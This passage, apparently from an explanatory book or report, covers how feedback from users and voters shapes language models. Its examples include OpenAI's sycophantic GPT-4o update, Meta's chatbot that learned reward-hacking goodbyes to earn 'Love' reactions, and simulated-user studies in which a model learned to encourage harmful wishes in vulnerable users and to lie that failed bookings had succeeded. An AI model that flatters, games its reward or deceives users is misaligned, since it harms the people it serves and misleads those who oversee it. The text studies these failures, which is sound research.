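Most of the reduction in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. A Democrat, for instance, would see fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many attacks on Republicans. People's feelings about the two sides after reading did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. So a feed that gives people what they ask for could be calmer but more one-sided.

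The effect might be smaller on a real platform. The new feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, and these may have included few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The team had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. On Facebook, other researchers found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, but they defined groups by race or religion rather than politics.

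Milli and colleagues also tried a small change to how they ranked tweets with the same score, of which there were many. The original version had broken these ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards either side, the feed had much less hostility and no longer favoured the reader's own side. Users' answers still decided most of the ranking, but the researchers added the rule that made the feed less one-sided because they had decided, without a vote by users, that hostility was bad.

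## ChatGPT's thumbs-up button and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users decide for themselves when to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on an answer, whereas Facebook and TikTok choose which viewers to survey. In April 2025 OpenAI used these button presses as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

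### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29, 2025, and gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, when it trains ChatGPT. These measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of past conversations.

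It is unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI first described them as a normal part of how it trained its models, but later said that the update had introduced them as an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI used the ratings in some other way to train earlier versions.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new version praised weak ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

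### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI had tested the update in three ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and discouraged it in its published guidelines for model behaviour. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

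In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to employees, OpenAI tried several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

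The A/B test was a weak check because, like Meta's tests of its video ranking, it measured much the same thing as the reward. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model could get more thumbs-up ratings just by flattering people.

The public reaction was much worse than the A/B results. Many people complained about unearned praise. For example, when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". But the people who complained publicly were also self-selected, so the backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked the update. Flattery may also be pleasant in a single answer but tiresome over a weekend. If so, a test that counts reactions to single answers would miss the problem.

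### How much of the blame belongs to the button

OpenAI could see that the update was sycophantic but was less certain why. In what it called an early assessment, it wrote that each of its changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of training the same update again without the thumbs signal.

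Hill and Valentino-DeVries blame user feedback more firmly. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

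OpenAI's explanation that several harmless-looking changes added up is plausible, because training responds so strongly to small gaps in reward. Suppose the main reward signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each reduce that lead by 0.25. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.15 ahead, while both together put it 0.10 behind. In the idealised training run described earlier, with β = 10 and a model that starts out flattering half the time, the results would be:

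| Changes made | Lead of the honest answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 2% |
| Either one alone | 0.15 | 18% |
| Both | −0.10 | 73% |

OpenAI normally tests many adjustments separately and then combines them. For this update, even if the separate tests measured flattery, they would show a moderate increase and give little warning of the combined effect.

### What a button press records

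Few people press these buttons. At Meta, about one chatbot answer in a thousand gets a "Love" reaction. When so few people respond, even a tiny correlation between their opinions and whether they respond can cause a large error, as in the vaccine surveys.

People who do press a button usually judge the answer as soon as they have read it. Someone who asks for help with an angry letter to his sister can approve of the draft before he sends it, but nobody asks him to rate it again if she then stops speaking to him. He is also judging an answer about himself. Paid contractors are normally at a disadvantage because they have to guess what a stranger wanted, but they would have no reason to want this man to be in the right.

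Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to assess their business plans, and half the plans are bad. Of the people told their plan is good, 4% press thumbs up and none press thumbs down. Of the people told their plan is bad, 1% press thumbs up and 3% press thumbs down. An honest chatbot gets 25 thumbs up and 15 thumbs down, for an approval rate of 63%. A chatbot that praises every plan is wrong about half of them, but it gets 40 thumbs up and no thumbs down, for an approval rate of 100%.

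### How people rate flattering advice

The business example assumes people prefer to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave each participant a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsing model rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. They were also about a point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

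In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that the person who posted it was in the wrong. Participants again rated the flattering reply higher in quality, by about 9–15% across the experiments, and it had a larger effect on how right they felt. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

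Everyone in these experiments rated an answer, so the preference for flattery did not come from self-selection. A company's ratings would still favor flattery if every user pressed a button.

The size of the preference matters because training magnifies it. The margin of error in the live-chat experiment implies that if you picked one participant at random from each group, the one with the flattering model would give the higher quality rating about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. A reward model trained on comparisons with that split would score flattering answers about 0.36 higher. At β = 10, a model that initially flattered half the time would end up flattering 97% of the time if nothing else in its training opposed it.

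That calculation probably overstates the danger for ordinary advice, because the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval. The team had tried neutral answers, but participants often took them as approval. A tactful answer that explained the other person's side might lose fewer points than a disapproving one. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people the chatbot endorsed may have been in the right. The Reddit disputes avoid this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

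Users may not be able to correct for flattery. Participants rated flattering and disapproving answers about equally objective (Fortune, 2026). Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that the same reply came from a person. Those told it came from AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgment just as much.

The behaviour is common in released models. The team gave 11 of them, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The results can't show how much of this came from button presses, because the companies trained the models in different ways and mostly didn't publish the details.

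### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta has directly tested button feedback as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn Love reactions, which users give by holding down on a message and choosing a heart.

The team also considered thumbs ratings, but chose hearts partly because they were more strongly associated with new users still being active a week or two later. When a user hearted 10 percentage points more of their first day's answers, their odds of still being active were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, because people who already like a chatbot may both heart its answers and return. A 10-point difference is also a hundred times the usual hearting rate of 0.1%.

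The reward model learned from a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a Love reaction. The other 900,000 served as negative examples, although most of those users had presumably just not reacted. If an answer fixed someone's spreadsheet but the user didn't react, the conversation counted against answers of that kind. Love reactions were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so the reward model learned mainly from what people like in those settings.

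The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the Love rate when each version went live. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people rarely heart a refusal. The team tried to filter out the training examples that caused this, with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward.

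They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgments. The weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
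| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The Love reward clearly did what the team designed it to do. The 28% gain at the higher weight is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% gain at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many.

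The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart to the last message of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. In one example, a chatbot trained for Love answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

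This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The goodbyes were easy to notice, but they can account for only a little of the gain. In a million answers, the most Love-trained version wrote "bye" about 21,000 more times than the original. If saying "bye" raises an answer's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the goodbyes account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, and it is much harder to tell whether that was a real improvement or another way to exploit the reward. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

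Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale, the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions means annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56% of the time. That is a moderate loss, but it conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction of increases of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The team judged the lower weight the better compromise.

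The team didn't report whether people were better off with the chatbot that received more hearts, or even whether more of them came back. Based on the team's retention figures, 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers would raise the odds that a user stayed by about 0.02%, assuming the relationship is causal.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

Meta's experiment measured average changes in behaviour, which can hide harm if a model behaves differently with different users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored this possibility with simulated users.

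They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to users played by other language models, which rated its answers. The team trained it to produce more answers like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst, then repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
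|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Travel booking | Hearing that a booking had worked, when a hidden error had stopped it | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having a good time after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

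A model predictably learns to give bad advice if every user rewards it. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy-chat users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by clues to their character in the conversations. The other 98% of users never saw the behaviour, so their conversations did nothing to discourage it.

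An ordinary A/B test would favor a model that gave harmful encouragement to a small group of users who liked it. If the encouragement raised approval among 2% of users from 50% to 100%, average approval would rise by one percentage point, and other users would notice no difference. Paid raters offer some protection, because a model usually has no information about the rater and so can't tailor its answer to that person's weaknesses.

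Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from outright lies to subtler attempts to put the user off travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

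These results show that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but they don't show how often this happens in real training. The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues call their risky-choice setting unrealistic. In the 2% experiment, the background information described some users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to identify. The team reports that the effect persisted without that description and that larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The researchers didn't test real people, partly for ethical reasons.

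Nobody knows what share of ChatGPT's users would reward harmful encouragement. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the group at risk could be much larger, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

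### The case for listening to users

Paid raters also miss problems. They follow guidelines that researchers wrote, their priorities may differ from those of people who use a chatbot every day, and they rarely depend on the answers. Anthropic's early raters often preferred answers with broken web links, but a user who needs the page will click the link and find that it doesn't work. OpenAI similarly defends thumbs ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

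Real use also produces enormous numbers of ratings, and they are easier to train on than they look. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad, to imitate data from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

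The GPT-4o episode is partly an argument for user feedback. OpenAI's offline tests missed the sycophancy, but the company recognised it within two days from early usage and users' reactions. Much of that feedback included words and examples, which a button press lacks.

Thumbs-down ratings can therefore help developers find answers to investigate, even if training a model to earn thumbs-up ratings is risky. Developers can also try to stop charm from making up for a less helpful answer, which can happen when a system adds a Love reward to a helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting Love only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness. They had not tested the idea, and it would work only as well as the helpfulness scores, which come from paid annotators.

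### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned an optional trial phase for users who want to comment before a release. Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

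In its first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH had done well on daily return visits, and people in the live-chat experiment were more inclined to return to the flattering model, so rewarding return visits could have made the problem worse. It might be better to ask people a week later whether the advice had turned out well, although only some would answer.

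OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against flattery. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI measured these improvements itself, and if it used the same grading method in training and testing, the results may leave out kinds of flattery that the method doesn't detect.

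In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards for helping people in distress. It also introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI has since let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

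OpenAI did not announce an end to training on user feedback. GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer a question, is continuously trained on users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The system card doesn't specify whether thumbs ratings still reward the answers themselves. It also dates from August 2025, so it can't show what OpenAI does in late 2026, since a developer can change its reward signals without telling anyone. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle.

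## Chatbot Arena: public votes that rank and train language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which companies made them, whereas people who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button know whose product they are judging. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set it up in 2023 to rank language models. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

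### From one vote to a ranking

A visitor types their own message, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for the better model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single answer from each model.

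The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and scales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. It shows some models far more often than others, so it gives more weight to votes on the models it shows less often (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose scores are higher by more than the margins of error, so several models can share a rank.

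On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the second model and 26 more than the tenth. These leads are so small that, leaving ties aside, voters would prefer the first model to the second 51% of the time and to the tenth 54%.

### Two routes from votes to training

Developers can train directly on what visitors write and choose. The site releases a fraction of its data, according to LMArena's (2025) leaderboard policy. A developer that runs its own model for the site also receives every prompt sent to that model.

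In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this data helps. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena conversations. They then had GPT-4o judge each copy's answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, against those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

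| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that training on the data makes models better at the Arena rather than better in general. The MMLU scores are weak support for this, because chat transcripts would not be expected to improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry, and answering people's questions better is a real improvement. Their evidence on repeated prompts is stronger. Of the prompts they received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, so a developer who has one month's prompts has already seen some of the prompts that models will be tested on the next month.

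The second route does not require training on the votes. Developers often finish with several candidate versions of a model, and they can enter these on the site under code names and release whichever scores highest. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Choosing a release this way is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it builds the voters' tastes into the released model. Arena tells its visitors that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

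### Who votes, and on which prompts

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the public voting records identify each voter only by a code derived from a network address. Because the records don't include voters' ages, education or jobs, researchers who use them can't weight the votes to match any population.

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers. Singh and colleagues say voters lean towards software developers, and note that a released sample of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site has since grown to more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, but these figures don't show how many votes come from each country or what kind of people cast them.

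Visitors also decide whether to vote. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports totals of over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across the whole platform, which includes images and code as well as text. That is about 12 votes per 100 conversations, although some conversations were with a single model, so visitors had nothing to compare.

The mix of prompts affects the scores even if every voter judges well. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. If half the prompts were about Python games and half about films, GPT-4 would win 75% of the time and lead by about 190 points. If a tenth were about Python games and the rest about films, it would win 57% of the time and lead by about 50 points.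 The actual mix has changed a lot. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

Voters' standards have also risen. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had themselves not changed. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became stricter over time, and people who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024.

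This is good evidence for using comparisons rather than ratings, because voters who become stricter do so for both answers, and the effect mostly cancels out. The change in standards would still affect a developer who used "both are bad" votes as examples of unacceptable answers, since voters in 2024 applied a higher standard than voters in 2023. Chen and colleagues could remove most of this drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month.

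Researchers have shown that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first, and that people can manipulate the vote.

### Whether voters notice errors

Chiang and colleagues compared votes with the judgments of experts, who were Berkeley graduate students. The students judged a sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models without knowing which model wrote which answer, and spent three to five minutes checking the facts in each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The team attributes most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

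Those agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo won about 80% of the votes and 83–89% of the experts' verdicts. Leaving ties aside, a voter and an expert who chose at random in those proportions would still agree 67–75% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reliable a single vote is.

Chatbot Arena voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, while two experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. On the Arena's scale, these rates correspond to a lead of about 250 points among voters and 330 to 370 among the experts. The voters put the models in the right order but understated the difference. That is reassuring when one model is much better than another, but today's leading models are a few points apart, and a shared tendency among voters to miss errors could easily reverse their order.

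In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers and experts to rate machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. These raters weren't Arena visitors, but visitors have even less reason to check answers because they aren't paid.

Arena has started to rely on more than votes for some tasks. It says Agent Arena, its 2026 leaderboard for systems that carry out long tasks, can measure whether a task succeeded and how often a model made things up.

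### Length, formatting and tone

Visitors tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, measured this in August 2024 and introduced a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it adds four style differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4)))

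Here z1 measures how much longer answer A is than answer B, and z2, z3 and z4 compare their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each measure, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers by their total. If A has 520 tokens (words or parts of words) and B has 500, the result is 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the results so that their effects are comparable.

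The regression estimates the four γ values and the models' scores together from the votes. If the longer answer tends to win regardless of which model wrote it, γ1 is positive and accounts for some of those wins, which would otherwise have raised the scores of models that write long answers.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised in the usual way, dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time. Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length (the γ for lists rises to 0.111), presumably because longer answers contain more formatting.

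The correction changed some models' ranks considerably:

| Model | Rank without control | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are small, cheap models that had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the correction, they fell below most of the larger models.

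Tone may also affect votes. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they added emoji counts and the sentiment of each answer to the regression. A cheerful tone differs from sycophancy, but both could win a model votes.

### Is style a bias or a preference?

Style control discounts some formatting that helps readers. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, so a visitor who votes for an answer because of them is responding to a real advantage. LMSYS accepts this, and presents style control as a way to see the effects of style and content separately rather than as the one true ranking.

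The correction can also remove credit for substance. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning for a logic puzzle, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, the regression still attributes part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Randomly showing visitors either a plain or a formatted version of the same content would measure how much formatting alone changes votes.

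Chatbot Arena mostly records the reactions of people who try a single question. They may be impressed by a long answer with headings and bold text, but may wish such answers were shorter if they read twenty a day.

Making every answer longer is far easier than making every answer correct, so a system trained on the votes will probably learn to win them through style first. In the idealised training run described earlier, with β = 10, a model that wrote the longer kind of answer half the time would end up writing it 92% of the time. People choosing a chatbot can reasonably use the uncorrected ranking, because they will have to read the chatbot's style every day, but developers who train on the votes have a much stronger reason to correct for style.

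### Private tests and unequal data

Singh and colleagues made their most serious accusations about how the site treated different developers. They analysed about two million battles and 243 models, and found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased versions in private. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in March 2025, and Google had ten between January and March. The researchers found none from university laboratories. The site published only the score of the version that a company released.

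A developer with many tries can get a higher score by luck. To demonstrate this, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that picks its highest score benefits from this noise. With a margin of error of 21 points, the best of 27 identical versions would on average score about 21 points too high.

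Arena's better argument is that this luck fades as new votes arrive after release. It calculated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tested versions and 3,000 votes, and would then shrink towards zero. It also rejected the claim that private testing can add 100 points. That figure came from a simulation, and it depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

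If the versions really do differ, the gain from choosing among them doesn't fade. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison objected to the site's first response, arguing that selective publication encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other versions did. If voters favour long, cheerful answers, the top-ranked of 27 versions will tend to be long-winded and cheerful, and new votes from the same kind of people will confirm the choice.

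Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena replied that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. The audit's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree when they count the same models, but they disagree about whether the division is fair. Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and those models often come from the largest companies.

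Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for, and it had helped Cohere test nine. It promised to make the rule on multiple versions explicit and to mark retired models clearly. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the winner's score will be provisional until that version has 2,000 new votes. Arena did not accept the recommendation to publish every tested version's score.

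The company now has a commercial interest in these decisions. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers that most of the company's early revenue came from a few large customers, including leading AI laboratories.

### Llama 4

In early April 2025, soon after Meta's 27 private tests, its new model Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" instead of the one it had released to the public, which is the likely explanation according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

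The complaints therefore don't show that the voters judged badly, because the voters may have preferred the more conversational version. But people who relied on the ranking to choose a model got one that those voters had not judged. Arena wrote in its reply to Singh and colleagues that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Yet its rules had failed to prevent this mismatch between the ranked model and the released one. The September 2025 policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

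It isn't public whether the version Meta entered was one of the 27, or how Meta had tuned it. The episode is evidence that a leaderboard score can belong to a different model from the one people use, but it shows less clearly what won the votes.

### HUMAINE: recruiting voters by group

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, built HUMAINE, an alternative to the Arena that records who its voters are. It recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages before judging, and the median conversation had six turns, compared with the Arena's early average of 1.3.

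The team fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. It gives each of the 28 language models an overall score, plus an adjustment for each group of raters. The team weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall.

Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the young and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, ranking first among them in both countries. A site with mostly young voters could therefore rank a different model first than a site whose voters matched the population. The Arena's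 public records don't show whether its voters are mostly young or match the population.

Some of this movement is chance. Each group made roughly 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model on average, and many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. But chance should affect all three traits about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two.

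HUMAINE also asked about four specific qualities. Ties made up 10% of overall verdicts but 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to compare models on these qualities. Someone who asks two chatbots for a soup recipe learns little about which would give safer medical advice. A developer who trains on overall verdicts from such conversations therefore gets very little information about safety, even if the voters are representative.

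Better recruitment does not make votes a test of accuracy either. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of standardised technical tests. Petrova and colleagues take this as a sign that such tests do not measure what people value, but it could also mean that voters overlook the abilities being tested.

HUMAINE's participants had also chosen to join Prolific, a form of self-selection that census weights can't fully correct. The study did not balance its groups by education or gender, and it covered only two countries.

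## PRISM and Community Alignment: recruiting raters from many countries

HUMAINE recorded who its voters were, but only in the United States and Britain. Two other public data sets cover more of the world. PRISM has ratings from people born in 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, has choices that people made in five languages. The Community Alignment team also found a problem that better recruitment can't solve.

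### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. In the United States and Britain, they aimed for at least 300 people in each country and matched the samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop a few countries from dominating.

Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should match their own values. Ratings for this averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

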